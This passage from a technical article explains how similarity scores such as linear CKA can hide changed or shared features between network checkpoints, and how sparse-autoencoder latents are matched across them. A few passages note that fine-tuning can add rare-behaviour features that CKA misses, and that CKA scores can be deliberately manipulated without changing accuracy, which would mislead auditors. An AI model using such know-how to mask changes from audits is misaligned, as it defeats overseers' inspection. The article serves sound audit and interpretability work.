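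Now suppose one feature has variance 50, the other 99 have variance 1, and those 99 are all replaced. Linear CKA is $2500/2599 \approx 0.96$, Procrustes similarity is $50/149 \approx 0.34$, and mean CCA is 0.01. Someone who looked only at CKA would conclude that the layer had barely changed, although 99 of its 100 features are new.

Deleting the 99 small features without replacing them lowers CKA even less. The late matrix then has a smaller norm, so the score is the square root of the ratio above, about 0.98. *Normalized Space Alignment* (2024) repeats Ding and colleagues' deletion test on an image classifier, ResNet-18, and reports an average CKA threshold of 99% over the first and last layers, close to the figure for BERT.

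In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) derived the formulas for the CKA and Procrustes scores that result when random noise of equal variance replaces a single principal component. The formulas are approximate in this case because the noise correlates slightly with the remaining components by chance, but these correlations shrink as the number of inputs grows. The predicted scores closely matched the actual scores on five sets of recordings from monkeys' brains.

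They also started from pure noise and adjusted it step by step to raise its similarity to a real recording. The component with the largest variance appeared first. Smaller components appeared at much higher scores when the target was CKA than when it was Procrustes. One recording came from monkeys that had to attend to either the colour or the motion of moving dots. Even when CKA was close to 1, a decoder identified which of the two the monkey was attending to less accurately from the artificial data than from the recording. On the same recording, a high Procrustes score guaranteed a high CKA score, but a high CKA score did not guarantee a high Procrustes score.

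The derivation assumes perpendicular directions, which superposition rules out. If directions overlap and each new feature has the same direction as the one it replaces, every pair of features contributes a term $\lambda_i \lambda_j \cos^2\theta_{ij}$, where $\theta_{ij}$ is the angle between their directions. The numerator includes only pairs in which neither feature was replaced, and the denominator includes all pairs. The exact score changes, but a feature with very large variance still dominates it.

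### Why a different weighting is not enough

Researchers can change how a similarity score weights components. Procrustes and CCA give small components more weight. Kornblith and colleagues show that a regularised form of CCA can move gradually between plain CCA, linear regression and linear CKA.

A single score also doesn't identify which features changed, however the features are weighted. In a layer with 100 features of equal variance, replacing the first 50 leaves a completely different set of original features than replacing the last 50, but CKA, Procrustes and CCA all give 0.50 in both cases.

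A similarity score also doesn't determine how many features changed. In the earlier layer with one large feature and 99 small ones, we can instead keep all the small features and alter the large one slightly, so that its new profile has a correlation of 0.98 with the old one and the altered part is unrelated to anything else in the layer. The numerator of CKA is then $2500 \times 0.98^2 + 99 = 2500$, exactly as before.

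| Layer | Change | Linear CKA | Procrustes similarity | Mean squared CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One feature of variance 50, 99 of variance 1 | Replace all 99 small features | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.01 |
| The same | Shift the large feature's profile slightly | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 100 features of equal variance | Replace features 1 to 50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The same | Replace features 51 to 100 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

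Computing several scores would separate the first two rows, but not the last two. One could also look at the agreement for each principal component instead of combining them all into one score, as Kornblith and colleagues do in one analysis. They describe this as less convenient than a summary number but more complete. This approach shows which components two networks share, but a component is not necessarily a feature. When several features have equal variance, any rotation of their directions gives an equally valid set of components.

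### Why features differ in variance

The 50-to-1 ratio is made up, but trained networks have similar kinds of imbalance. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) discusses a small network that learned to give two yes-or-no answers about a list of 32 binary inputs. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) describes the experiment in detail. The easy feature is the value of one input, and the hard feature is whether the sum of four others is odd. After training, the network got both right on every test example.

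The researchers then examined the last hidden layer, where both features have the same role: each determines one output through a linear readout. They measured each feature's share of the variance by using linear regression to predict the layer's activations from the feature's value. The easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard one for about 5%. Most neurons responded to the easy feature, and even those that carried information about the hard one usually responded more to the easy one.

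CKA squares differences in variance, so a feature with ten times the variance of another gets a hundred times the weight. Suppose further training replaced the hard feature, which has the lower variance, with an unrelated feature of the same variance and left the rest of the layer unchanged. If the hard feature's direction was perpendicular to the others, CKA would still be 0.99 or higher, even though one of the network's two answers would now depend on a different feature.

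Lampinen and colleagues ran a related comparison with RSA, using five networks for each combination of tasks. Networks that had learned both features looked very similar to networks that had learned only the easy one, and very different from networks that had learned only the hard one. A researcher who knew nothing about the tasks could have missed that the first group also computed the hard feature.

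Part of the imbalance comes from the order of learning. The network learned the easy feature almost at once, but its share of the variance kept growing long afterwards, especially while the network was learning the hard one. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the network on the hard feature first, the imbalance shrank but did not disappear. The number of ways to compute a hard feature also contributes. To account for this, Lampinen and colleagues repeated the regression with every combination of the four relevant inputs as a predictor, which captures intermediate steps as well as the final answer. When they used this broader measure and trained the network on the hard feature first, the imbalance disappeared.

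How often a feature occurs also matters. In another experiment, the networks learned features that were present in either 50% or 10% of the examples. The rarer features explained less variance, even though accuracy was perfect for all of them. Lampinen and colleagues attribute this to rarer features receiving fewer effective updates and being learned later, but some of the difference follows from the definition of variance. A feature that adds a vector of length $s$ on a fraction $p$ of inputs has variance $s^2 p(1-p)$. This is $0.25\,s^2$ for a feature present in half the inputs, $0.09\,s^2$ for one present in a tenth, and about $0.001\,s^2$ for one present in a thousandth. CKA therefore gives the last feature roughly 60,000 times less weight than an equally strong one present in half the inputs.

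A high similarity score can hide features added by fine-tuning, which is a problem for audits of fine-tuned models. These features are learned late by definition, and one that controls a rare behaviour will be active on few inputs. An auditor could raise the feature's variance by including more inputs in the probe set that trigger it, but would have to know what to look for.

The bias towards easy features was common, appearing in simple networks, transformers and convolutional networks, but there were exceptions. In some simple networks trained with dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, the bias slightly favoured the hard feature. Some residual image networks were biased towards shape, although colour was easier to learn. These experiments used small networks and mostly artificial tasks, so the 50% and 5% figures are not estimates for a large language model.

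Duplication can also make variance unequal, and *Contravariance Theory* (2026) lists it among the factors that affect linear CKA. If 50 neurons respond identically to a feature, each with variance 1, the layer has a single direction with variance 50. The constructed example could therefore use a layer of 149 neurons in which every feature is equally strong in each neuron that carries it, but 50 neurons carry the same feature.

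### A few dominant inputs

A large component can also come from a small part of the probe set. Researchers often plot CKA between every pair of layers in a network as a heatmap. In very deep or wide image classifiers, these heatmaps contain large blocks of consecutive layers with scores near 1. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022) investigated the cause of these blocks in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*.

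Inside a block, the first principal component explains most of the variance. As its share approaches 100% in both layers, the other terms in CKA become negligible and the score approaches $\langle u_1, v_1 \rangle^2$, the squared correlation between the two first components. Nguyen and colleagues found that most images had small values on this component, but a few had values orders of magnitude larger. These dominant images shared simple properties, such as blue backgrounds in one network and white backgrounds in another that differed only in its random initialization.

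The dominant images produced very large activations throughout the block. To check that the background was responsible, the researchers filled each image with the colour of its top left pixel. The network that responded to blue backgrounds produced even larger activations for plain blue images, but not for plain white ones.

Removing the most dominant 10% of images from the probe set eliminated the block in all three networks tested this way, and removing 1% was enough in one of them. The high scores therefore depended on how the layers represented a small minority of images. Nguyen and colleagues already used an unbiased estimator of CKA, so correcting for a small probe set does not solve this problem. Switching from a linear to a Gaussian kernel weakened the blocks but did not remove them.

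They also followed a 110-layer network through 300 passes over its training data. Some of the block structure was visible after the first pass, and the heatmap changed little after the twentieth. But when they compared the checkpoints with the finished network, the layers inside the block were still very different, especially in the first half of training, and the dominant images kept changing. Two checkpoints can thus have almost identical heatmaps while their layers respond most strongly to different images. Here, CKA detected the change only when the researchers used it to compare one checkpoint with another.

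The study covers image classifiers that are large for the small datasets they were trained on, and Nguyen and colleagues leave language models to future work. Even so, it is easy to check a score by removing the inputs with the largest activations, recomputing it, and seeing whether it stays high.

### Copying through the residual stream

Networks with residual connections have high scores between neighbouring layers for a simpler reason. Each block only adds to the residual stream,

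$$x_{\ell+1} = x_{\ell} + f_{\ell}(x_{\ell}),$$

so everything in $x_\ell$ is still in $x_{\ell+1}$ unless the block cancels it. If the stream contains 100 features of equal variance and a block adds 10 new ones on unused directions, CKA between the stream before and after the block is $\sqrt{100/110} \approx 0.95$. The block has computed ten new features, but the score mostly reflects the hundred that it left alone.

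Kornblith and colleagues saw this pattern in a 62-layer residual network. Their heatmap looked like a grid because activations recorded after a residual addition were similar to each other but not to activations from inside the blocks. Anyone comparing layers of a transformer therefore needs to know where in each block the activations came from.

The same copying can hide differences between checkpoints. Suppose each of 12 blocks writes ten features of equal variance to the stream, and fine-tuning replaces all ten features from the last block but leaves the other blocks unchanged. Comparing the final stream before and after fine-tuning gives a CKA of $110/120 \approx 0.92$. Comparing only the vectors that the last block adds gives 0. The second comparison shows that the change is in the last block, but it doesn't identify the new features.

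### Whether a low-variance change matters

Defenders of CKA can reply that small components deserve little weight because they are mostly noise. When Kornblith and colleagues compared networks with different random starts, the directions the networks shared were mainly those with the largest variance. The penultimate layer had about ten of these, the same as the number of image classes. The networks classified well even though most of their smaller directions differed. Lampinen and colleagues concede part of this point. Their network has only two outputs, so all but two dimensions of its last hidden layer must be irrelevant to its behaviour, and a score that ignored variance would introduce a large bias of its own.

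Variance is still an unreliable guide to importance. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) examines the raw pixels of CIFAR-10, where the 16 largest components contain about 72% of the variance. A convolutional network given only those components reached at least 99% accuracy on its training images but only about 43% on new ones. The smaller components evidently contain much of what a classifier needs, although the paper finds they aren't useful when classification has to withstand small malicious changes to the image. These are components of the input, so the result doesn't carry over directly to activations.

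Large components can be dispensable, too. Nguyen and colleagues trained networks with a penalty that applied whenever the first component explained more than 20% of a layer's variance. This removed the blocks without reducing accuracy, so the component that had dominated the scores was clearly not necessary for good performance, though the researchers warn that the penalty may have had other effects.

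The most direct evidence comes from changing activations and observing the output. Lampinen and colleagues calculated the difference between the average patterns for "hard feature present" and "hard feature absent", then added or subtracted multiples of it in the last hidden layer. This could flip the network's answer about the hard feature on every test example without changing its answer about the easy one. Flipping an answer took a smaller shift along the low-variance direction than along the high-variance one. In that network, a change too small to affect CKA would have reversed an output.

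An experimenter could test a pair of checkpoints in much the same way. If the coordinates have stayed roughly the same, one can run the late checkpoint, substitute the early checkpoint's activations where the two differ, and see whether the behaviour reverts. Training a classifier on the activations is easier but gives weaker evidence, because it shows that information is present, not that the network uses it. For a whole set of checkpoints, one can use the procedure of Ding and colleagues, which measures how well the score predicts differences in the behaviour of interest. All of these tests need inputs that activate the changed feature, or a real change will look harmless.

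Interventions can also miss features. Lampinen and colleagues note that researchers usually choose what to intervene on with tools such as principal components or regression, which favour high-variance features. A strong intervention on one feature can mask the contribution of another, making the first appear to be the only cause. A successful intervention therefore confirms that a candidate feature matters, but it cannot rule out others that nobody has extracted yet.

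## How a low similarity score can hide shared features

Two networks can represent exactly the same features and still get a linear CKA score near 0 when both use superposition but pack the features into their neurons differently. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Representational Alignment of Neural Systems in Superposition*, worked out how far the score falls.

### The score for identical features

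Suppose both networks encode the same $n$ features linearly in $m$ neurons, with $m < n$. (Here $n$ counts features, not inputs.) As in the earlier formula $y = Az$, an input with feature strengths $z$ produces activations $Az$ in one network and $Bz$ in the other, where the columns of $A$ and $B$ are the feature directions. If the rows of $Z$ are the feature strengths for $N$ inputs, the activation matrices are $X = ZA^{\top}$ and $Y = ZB^{\top}$.

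The derivation also assumes that the features have mean zero and variance 1 and are uncorrelated. For a large probe set, $Z^{\top}Z$ is then close to $N$ times the identity matrix, so

$$X^{\top}Y = A Z^{\top} Z B^{\top} \approx N A B^{\top}, \qquad \lVert X^{\top}Y \rVert_F^2 \approx N^2\, \mathrm{tr}(A^{\top}A\, B^{\top}B).$$

The same step works for the denominator, and the factors of $N$ cancel:

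$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) \to \frac{\mathrm{tr}(G_A G_B)}{\lVert G_A \rVert_F \, \lVert G_B \rVert_F}, \qquad G_A = A^{\top}A, \quad G_B = B^{\top}B .$$

The formula no longer contains the feature strengths. It is now the cosine similarity of two Gram matrices, $n$-by-$n$ tables of dot products between feature directions. The diagonal entries are the squared lengths of the directions, and the off-diagonal entries measure how much each pair of features interferes. RSA has the same limit if it compares inputs by dot products, as Liu and colleagues do, rather than by correlations.

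In the two-neuron layer for cats, cars and text, every pair of directions has a dot product of $-0.5$. Another network might put cats at $(1, 0)$, cars at $(-1, 0)$ and text at $(0, 1)$. The dot product for cats and cars is then $-1$, and the other two are 0. If the three things occur independently and equally often, CKA between the layers is $4/\sqrt{4.5 \times 5} \approx 0.84$.

With many features and few neurons, the score can fall much further. Suppose every entry of $A$ and $B$ is an independent draw from a Gaussian distribution with variance 1. The diagonal entries of both Gram matrices are close to $m$, so their products add up to about $m^2 n$. The off-diagonal entries are positive or negative at random, independently in the two networks, so their products average out to zero in the numerator. In the denominator they are squared and do not cancel. The expected value of $\lVert G_A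 \rVert_F^2$ is $mn(m+n+1)$, which gives

$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \frac{m^2 n}{mn(m+n+1)} = \frac{m}{m+n+1}.$$

| Neurons encoding the same 1,000 features | Linear CKA | Linear regression ($R^2$) and mean squared CCA |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 500 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Linear regression and CCA ignore more differences than CKA does, but they can still give a low score to networks that share features. The neurons of each network span only $m$ of the $n$ dimensions of feature space, and two random choices of $m$ dimensions overlap by a fraction $m/n$ on average. No linear map from one network to the other can recover the part outside this overlap.

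The last row of the table has no superposition, yet CKA is only 0.50, because random directions are not perpendicular even when there are enough dimensions for them to be. Part of the fall in CKA therefore comes from the random arrangement rather than compression. If the neurons within each network were uncorrelated and had equal variance, CKA would also be $m/n$.

Liu and colleagues checked their theory in simulations with 1,000 features, 16,384 inputs and 200 random pairs of encodings per setting. All three measures (CKA, RSA and regression) fell steadily as the number of neurons decreased. A small set of inputs can hide this drop. With 100 neurons and only 100 inputs, the approximation that Murphy and colleagues quote gives a CKA of 0.50 for completely unrelated activations, far above the 0.09 that identical features would get with many inputs.

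### When the features are still recoverable

A low score doesn't necessarily mean that either network has lost information. Compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing, gives conditions under which an algorithm can recover all $n$ feature strengths exactly from only $m$ activations. The conditions are that at most $k$ features are active on any one input and that the encoding roughly preserves the distances between such sparse lists of strengths. Random Gaussian encodings very probably satisfy the second condition once $m$ exceeds some constant times $k \ln(n/k)$.

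For 1,000 features with 10 active at a time, $k \ln(n/k)$ is about 46. The constant isn't known in general, but 100 neurons could well be enough to recover every feature in both networks, even though their CKA is 0.09. With 64 features active at a time, $k \ln(n/k)$ is about 176, and 100 neurons are probably too few. Liu and colleagues argue that a comparison should count failures to recover features as real differences, because a network that can't separate two features doesn't represent them the same way as a network that can.

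### Fewer shared features, higher score

Low scores would be less of a problem if they at least ranked pairs of networks correctly. Suppose each network encodes $l$ features, and a fraction $u$ of them also occurs in the other network. Only shared features contribute to the numerator of CKA. For random encodings in $m_A$ and $m_B$ neurons, the same averages as before give

$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx u\, \sqrt{\frac{m_A}{m_A + l + 1}}\, \sqrt{\frac{m_B}{m_B + l + 1}} .$$

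A network with 1,000 features in 500 neurons has a CKA of about 0.17 with a 100-neuron network that has exactly the same features, and about 0.23 with a 500-neuron network that has only 700 of them. CKA therefore ranks the two pairs incorrectly, giving the higher score to the pair with fewer features in common.

Liu and colleagues found this inversion in simulations where each network had 1,000 features and the overlap ranged from 70% to 100%. They set one network's neuron count well above $k \ln(n/k)$ and varied the other's.

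When networks have the same width and the same number of features, the score is proportional to $u$, the fraction of features they share, so it ranks pairs correctly on average. Checkpoints of one network have the same width, but the number of features may grow during training. If two late checkpoints with 500 neurons shared all of their 2,000 features, the formula would give 0.20. Two early checkpoints that shared only 700 of 1,000 features would score higher, at 0.23.

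### Matching neurons one by one

Pairing individual neurons is even more fragile. A neuron that responds to one feature and a neuron that mixes $k$ uncorrelated features equally, including that one, have a correlation of $1/\sqrt{k}$. Longon and colleagues give the example of three features, where the correlation is 0.58. With 16 features, it is 0.25. When every neuron in one network responds to a single feature and every neuron in the other mixes $k$, the correlations in even the best possible pairing are reduced by a factor of $\sqrt{k}$.

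Even when both networks mix features, their neurons won't match well if they group the features differently. If one network's neurons combine features 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on, while the other's combine 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and so on, each neuron shares only one feature with its best match. With equal weights, the correlation between the two neurons is 0.5.

### Comparing latents instead of neurons

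If superposition causes the low scores, separating the features with SAEs should raise them. Longon and colleagues tested this first on their toy networks, where each of the 64 features appeared in 10% of examples. They trained a separate SAE on each network and compared the latents with soft matching, a form of one-to-one matching that allows fractional pairings.

For the 16-neuron and 32-neuron pairs of networks, the latents matched much better than the neurons had. The score for the 32-neuron pair, where both networks represented nearly all the features, approached 1. For the 8-neuron pair, replacing neurons with latents lowered the score. Longon and colleagues suspect that these two networks had few features in common, in which case the lower score would be more accurate.

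SAE latents are more numerous and sparser than neurons, and this alone might improve the match. To control for this, the researchers passed one network's activations through an SAE with random weights and matched the resulting latents to those from the other network's trained SAE. They attribute the gains to SAEs separating features, but acknowledge that an SAE might also construct representations that were not in the network.

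They then trained pairs of image classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, varying only the random start. The test covered an intermediate and a deep layer of two architectures, using 50,000 images:

| Network | Intermediate layer | Deep layer |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, a convolutional network | latents match worse than neurons | latents match better |
| ViT-B/16, a vision transformer | latents match better | latents match better, by a larger margin |

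Longon and colleagues suggest that the exception arose because ResNet50's intermediate layer has simpler features with little superposition, so the SAE's errors outweigh its benefits. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result. The score also fell for the 8-neuron networks, possibly for a different reason, which shows how hard a fall is to interpret. In real networks, where nobody knows the true features, a fall could mean that the SAE is poor or that the networks differ.

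Linear regression gave similarly mixed results. One network's latents generally predicted the other network's neurons better than the first network's neurons did. But using latents for both networks usually gave worse predictions than using neurons for both, and only the 32-neuron toy networks improved. Longon and colleagues think this is because two imperfect reconstructions compound each other's errors. They also predicted the brain responses of people looking at photographs. Replacing neurons with latents improved the predictions by 13.9% for ResNet50 and 3.5% for the vision transformer in the one person whose results they report in detail, and the other three people showed a similar pattern. The SAEs were not trained on any brain data, so fitting the target cannot explain the improvement.

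Liu and colleagues ran a more controlled test on simulated activations that encoded 1,024 features, with 32 or 64 active at a time. They first trained an SAE with the true feature strengths as its targets. When there were enough neurons to recover the features, regression between the two networks' latents gave an $R^2$ near 1. SAEs trained in the normal way, on activations alone, came close to that score and did much better than the raw activations. With too few neurons, scores fell for every version. The test favored the SAEs because they had exactly as many latents as there were features and the correct value of $k$, and nobody knows the number of features or the correct $k$ for a real network.

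Liu and colleagues' test on real networks used DINO and CLIP, two families of pretrained vision encoders. They compared 630 pairs of layers on 50,000 ImageNet images, holding back 10,000 for testing. In most cases, latents from one network predicted the other's activations better than raw activations did. This fits the theory, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because the latents might do better than linear regression on raw activations even without superposition. There are twice as many latents as dimensions in the layer, and they are not a linear function of it. They were also partly trained for the prediction task, since one SAE was trained jointly on each pair and its objective included reconstructing each network's activations from the other's latents.

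### Two checkpoints from one run

The formula $m/(m+n+1)$ describes networks whose encodings have nothing to do with each other. The late copy of a network inherits its encoding from the early copy, so this is a worst case. To see what happens in between, suppose each late feature direction is $r$ times the early one plus $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times a new random direction. The value of $r$ is then roughly the cosine of the angle between the early and late directions, and the Gram-matrix formula gives

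$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx r^2 + (1 - r^2)\,\frac{m}{m+n+1} .$$

| Cosine between early and late directions | CKA with 1,000 features in 100 neurons | CKA with 1,000 features in 500 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.09 | 0.33 |

All 1,000 features are the same in every row. If fine-tuning barely moves the feature directions, superposition will hardly lower the score. Over a long stretch of training, it could lower the score a lot. Stecher and colleagues found that the decoder directions of latents in Pythia-160M at step 1,000 were almost unrelated to their directions at the end of training, which would put that pair of checkpoints near the bottom of the table.

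CKA can be high even when each feature's direction in one checkpoint is unrelated to its direction in the other. If all the directions rotate together, each can end up at right angles to its old position while the Gram matrix, and therefore CKA, stays the same. This matters in work such as *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?* (2024), which uses CKA to study how representations change during training. A more informative check would match latents across two checkpoints and compare the dot products between pairs of their decoder directions within each checkpoint, since a shared rotation doesn't change these.

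Separately trained networks often score far higher than the worst case. Kornblith and colleagues found that CKA between networks with different random starts approached 1 as layers got wider. Liu and colleagues see this as support for their theory, since wider layers need less compression. But for 1,000 features in random encodings, the formula gives a score below 0.9 until the layer has about 9,000 neurons.

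Unequal variance offers another explanation. The theory gives every feature the same variance, but features in real networks differ in variance. Suppose one of the 1,000 features has half of the total variance, and two networks each encode all 1,000 in 100 neurons, independently of each other. The term for the large feature then dominates both the numerator and the denominator, and CKA is about 0.97, compared with 0.09 when the variances are equal. So CKA's bias toward high-variance features, which can hide changed features, can also cancel the effect of superposition, and a score near 1 doesn't show that the two encodings are alike.

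Liu and colleagues acknowledge two further limits. First, the theory doesn't cover features that occur together, as real ones often do, though the researchers expect its qualitative conclusions to still hold. Second, some prominent features may reliably have their own neurons, and encodings that share such neurons are not independent. The visual cortex appears to have neurons like these, since cells with similar responses are found there across individuals and even species.

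### Moving a few inputs

A low score can hide shared features even without superposition. Suppose a layer has 100 features of variance 1, and further training adds one feature of variance 50 in an unused direction. CKA between the old and new layers is $100/(\sqrt{100}\,\sqrt{2600}) \approx 0.20$, even though all 100 original features are intact.

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, analysed a change of this kind. Take a centred activation matrix $X$, leave a fraction $q$ of the inputs where they are, and move all the others the same distance $c$ in the same direction. As $c$ grows, linear CKA between the original and the altered copy approaches

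$$\frac{q}{1-q} \cdot \frac{\lVert \bar{x}_S \rVert^2}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \lVert x_i \rVert^2} \cdot \sqrt{D}, \qquad D = \frac{\big(\sum_i \lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2} .$$

Here $\bar{x}_S$ is the mean activation vector of the inputs that stayed, and the $\lambda_i$ are the variances of the principal components of $X$. $D$ estimates how many dimensions the activations effectively occupy. The formula makes sense because, at a large distance, the only difference between inputs that matters in the altered copy is whether they moved. CKA then measures how well this distinction matches the similarities in the original layer.

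In the extreme case, two layers represent every input identically except one. Suppose there are 10,000 inputs and 100 effective dimensions, and that input's activation vector has typical length in the first layer. As the input moves farther from the rest in the second layer, the similarity score approaches about 0.001, so the layers look unrelated even though they differ on only one input.

Such a shift may not affect the next layer. If the layer's incoming weights are perpendicular to the shift, its neurons receive the same input as before. The shift can also leave a classifier's decisions unchanged by moving a class away from the decision boundaries instead of across them.

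Davari and colleagues demonstrated this on a nine-layer image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. They took the last layer before the output, moved the activations for one class in a direction that didn't cross any boundary between classes, and recomputed CKA. The score quickly dropped to nearly 0, although one linear classifier could still sort both versions into the correct classes with over 90% accuracy. Moving a single image also lowered the score sharply, but the image had to move much further. In a separate test on artificial data, they drew 10,000 points from each of two neighbouring cubes in 1,000 dimensions and moved one cube away from the other. CKA soon fell below 0.2. A Gaussian kernel gave similar results unless it was so narrow that it compared only close neighbours.

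They then trained networks to produce whatever CKA scores they wanted. They took a trained classifier and trained it further to keep its outputs close to the original's while pushing the CKA scores between its layers towards a chosen pattern.

| Target for CKA between layers | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (original network) | 85.9% |
| High between the first and last layers | 85.4% |
| High between all layers | 85.5% |
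| Low between all layers | 85.4% |

The researchers could also make the heatmap of scores resemble a Christmas tree or a carrot, with accuracy between 85.3% and 85.7%. When they examined the last hidden layer of the network with high scores everywhere, they found that training had moved part of one class in a single direction. The objective did not specify this shift, but it is the kind that the theory describes. Similar accuracy doesn't prove that the altered networks kept all their features. The experiment with the moved class is better evidence about whether features were kept, because the researchers knew exactly what had changed.

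Davari and colleagues recommend using several measures and taking particular care when nobody knows how a model was trained, as with many downloaded models. They don't call for abandoning CKA, and they note that these shifts may never arise in many applications. For an auditor, the risk is that someone could deliberately alter a model's CKA scores without noticeably changing its accuracy.

Something similar may happen in ordinary training. The dominant images in Nguyen and colleagues' 110-layer network changed during training, which could explain much of the low CKA between its checkpoints and the finished network, even if the layers represented most other images in nearly the same way. Removing the inputs with the largest activations is therefore a useful check on low scores too. If the score rises sharply without them, the two checkpoints have more in common than the original score indicated.

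## Matching features by their activation profiles

To find out which features two checkpoints share, one can extract candidates from each and pair those that respond to the same inputs.

### From neurons to latents

Researchers first used this method to match neurons. In the image classifiers that Li and colleagues compared, 17% of first-layer neurons had no counterpart with a correlation above 0.5. The share was 37% in the second layer, 63% in the third, 92% in the fourth and 75% in the fifth.

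A missing counterpart could mean that the other network lacks the feature, or that it spreads the feature over several neurons. To find out, Li and colleagues predicted each neuron from a weighted sum of the other network's neurons, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. In the first two layers, a few neurons (on average 4.7 in the first and 2.5 in the second) predicted nearly as well as the whole layer. In the deeper layers, the predictions were poor even without the penalty, and they could not fully explain why. Superposition is one possible reason. Li and colleagues also suggested correlating the features of a single network across its training to see which form early and which change late.

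Researchers who match features by their activation profiles now mostly use SAE latents. Neurons that mix features match badly even when two networks share every feature, and some pairs of networks have no comparable neurons. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge et al., 2025) compared Pythia-160M, a transformer, with Mamba-130M, a language model that carries information forward in a running state instead of using attention. Each Pythia unit's highest correlation with any Mamba unit averaged 0.29 for neurons and 0.68 for latents. Latents have some advantage because there are more of them to choose from, but that doesn't explain the gap, since random baselines averaged 0.08 for neurons and no more than about 0.20 for latents.

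### The procedure

For an early and a late checkpoint, the steps are as follows.

1. Choose a probe set of $N$ inputs. Two language models need the same tokenizer, so that each position in a text holds the same token for both.
2. Train an SAE on the activations of each checkpoint, at each layer of interest.
3. Run the probe set through both checkpoints and their SAEs. Record the activation profile of every latent, $a_i \in \mathbb{R}^N$ for early latent $i$ and $b_j \in \mathbb{R}^N$ for late latent $j$.
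4. Drop the dead latents, which never or almost never fire.
5. Compute the correlation $r_{ij}$ between every early profile and every late one. If each profile has mean zero and length 1, the whole table is a single matrix product.
6. Assign partners using the table.
7. Accept only the pairs whose correlation exceeds a threshold.
8. Label each accepted pair "kept", each early latent without an accepted partner "lost", and each late latent without one "new".

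Step 4 is needed partly because a latent that never fires has a constant profile, so its correlation is undefined (zero divided by zero). Longon and colleagues split their probe data into five parts and deleted every latent that was silent throughout any one of them. Stecher and colleagues use a stricter rule and keep a latent only if it fires on at least 100 of their 20,000 text positions (0.5%). Filtering also makes the table of correlations much smaller. Each SAE on Pythia-160M has 49,152 latents, so a full table would have 2.4 billion correlations. The fully trained model has only about 600 active latents per layer, which reduces the table to roughly 360,000.

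The strict rule also removes live latents that rarely fire. A feature that controls an unusual behaviour after fine-tuning might fire on one position in a thousand, and the rule would then remove it before matching. An auditor looking for such features needs a lower cutoff and a much larger probe set.

### Why profiles survive a rotation

Suppose the late activations are the early ones after a rotation, $x' = Qx$ with $Q^{\top}Q = I$. Take the SAE trained on the early checkpoint and rotate it too, using $W'_{\mathrm{enc}} = W_{\mathrm{enc}}Q^{\top}$, $b' = Qb$ and $W'_{\mathrm{dec}} = QW_{\mathrm{dec}}$. On every input, the rotated encoder computes

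$$W'_{\mathrm{enc}}(x' - b') = W_{\mathrm{enc}}Q^{\top}Q(x - b) = W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b),$$

so every latent has exactly the same activation as before. The reconstruction error is also the same, since rotating a vector doesn't change its length. The late checkpoint therefore has a dictionary that is just as good as the early one and has identical profiles, although every decoder direction has moved. Whether an SAE trained from a new random start will find that dictionary is a separate question.

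Rotation can lower the correlations between neurons, however, because neurons stay on the axes while the activations rotate. If the two-neuron layer for cats, cars and text turns by 45 degrees, each neuron's best correlation with a neuron in the rotated copy falls to 0.71, while the three ideal latents still match perfectly.

Some researchers want a comparison that is sensitive to rotation. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, match neurons to test whether the responses of individual neurons recur across networks, which CKA and Procrustes cannot show. They found that individual responses recur more than chance would predict, even in deep layers. Matching neurons therefore compares the networks' axes, while applying the same algorithm to latents compares features whatever their direction.

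### Pearson or Spearman correlation

The usual measure is the Pearson correlation,

$$r(a, b) = \frac{\sum_{s}(a_s - \bar a)(b_s - \bar b)}{\lVert a - \bar a \rVert \, \lVert b - \bar b \rVert},$$

where $s$ runs over the probe inputs. It ignores the scale of each profile, which is why Li and colleagues chose it. They checked it against mutual information, a measure that also detects relationships that aren't straight lines. In the first layer, seven of the eight best-matched pairs stayed the same.

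The Spearman correlation replaces each activation with its rank and then applies the same formula. Järve and colleagues prefer it because stretching or compressing the late latent's activations doesn't change the correlation, as long as their order stays the same. Using ranks also limits the influence of a few extreme inputs, such as the dominant images that inflated CKA in Nguyen and colleagues' classifiers.

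For sparse latents, however, Spearman measures little more than whether two latents fire on the same inputs, and a barely positive activation counts almost as much as the strongest one. A latent that fires on 1% of inputs has a profile that is 99% zeros. The zeros are tied, so they all get the same average rank, and the active inputs take the top ranks. Nearly all the variance in the ranks comes from the gap between these two groups. Differences among the active inputs account for about $p^2/3$ of the variance, where $p$ is the share of inputs on which the latent fires. At 1%, this is about 0.003%.

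Pearson correlation has the opposite tendency. For example, two latents might each fire on 100 of 10,000 inputs, with an activation of 10 on 20 of those inputs and 1 on the other 80.

| Firings the two latents share | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| Only the 20 strong ones | 0.96 | 0.19 |
| Only the 80 weak ones | 0.03 | 0.80 |

Neither answer is wrong, but Pearson is closer to how people usually interpret a latent, which is by looking at the inputs that activate it most. Weak firings may be noise from the SAE, in which case Spearman gives them too much weight. The two measures differ less if the profiles contain activations from before the sparsity rule is applied, when far fewer of them are exactly zero. Computing both and looking at the pairs on which they disagree takes little effort.

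### Assigning partners

The simplest method matches each early latent $i$ to the late latent $j$ with the largest $r_{ij}$, which Li and colleagues call a semi-matching. Several early latents may share the same late match, and some late latents may have no match. The result also depends on the direction, so finding both lost and new features requires matching once from early to late and once from late to early.

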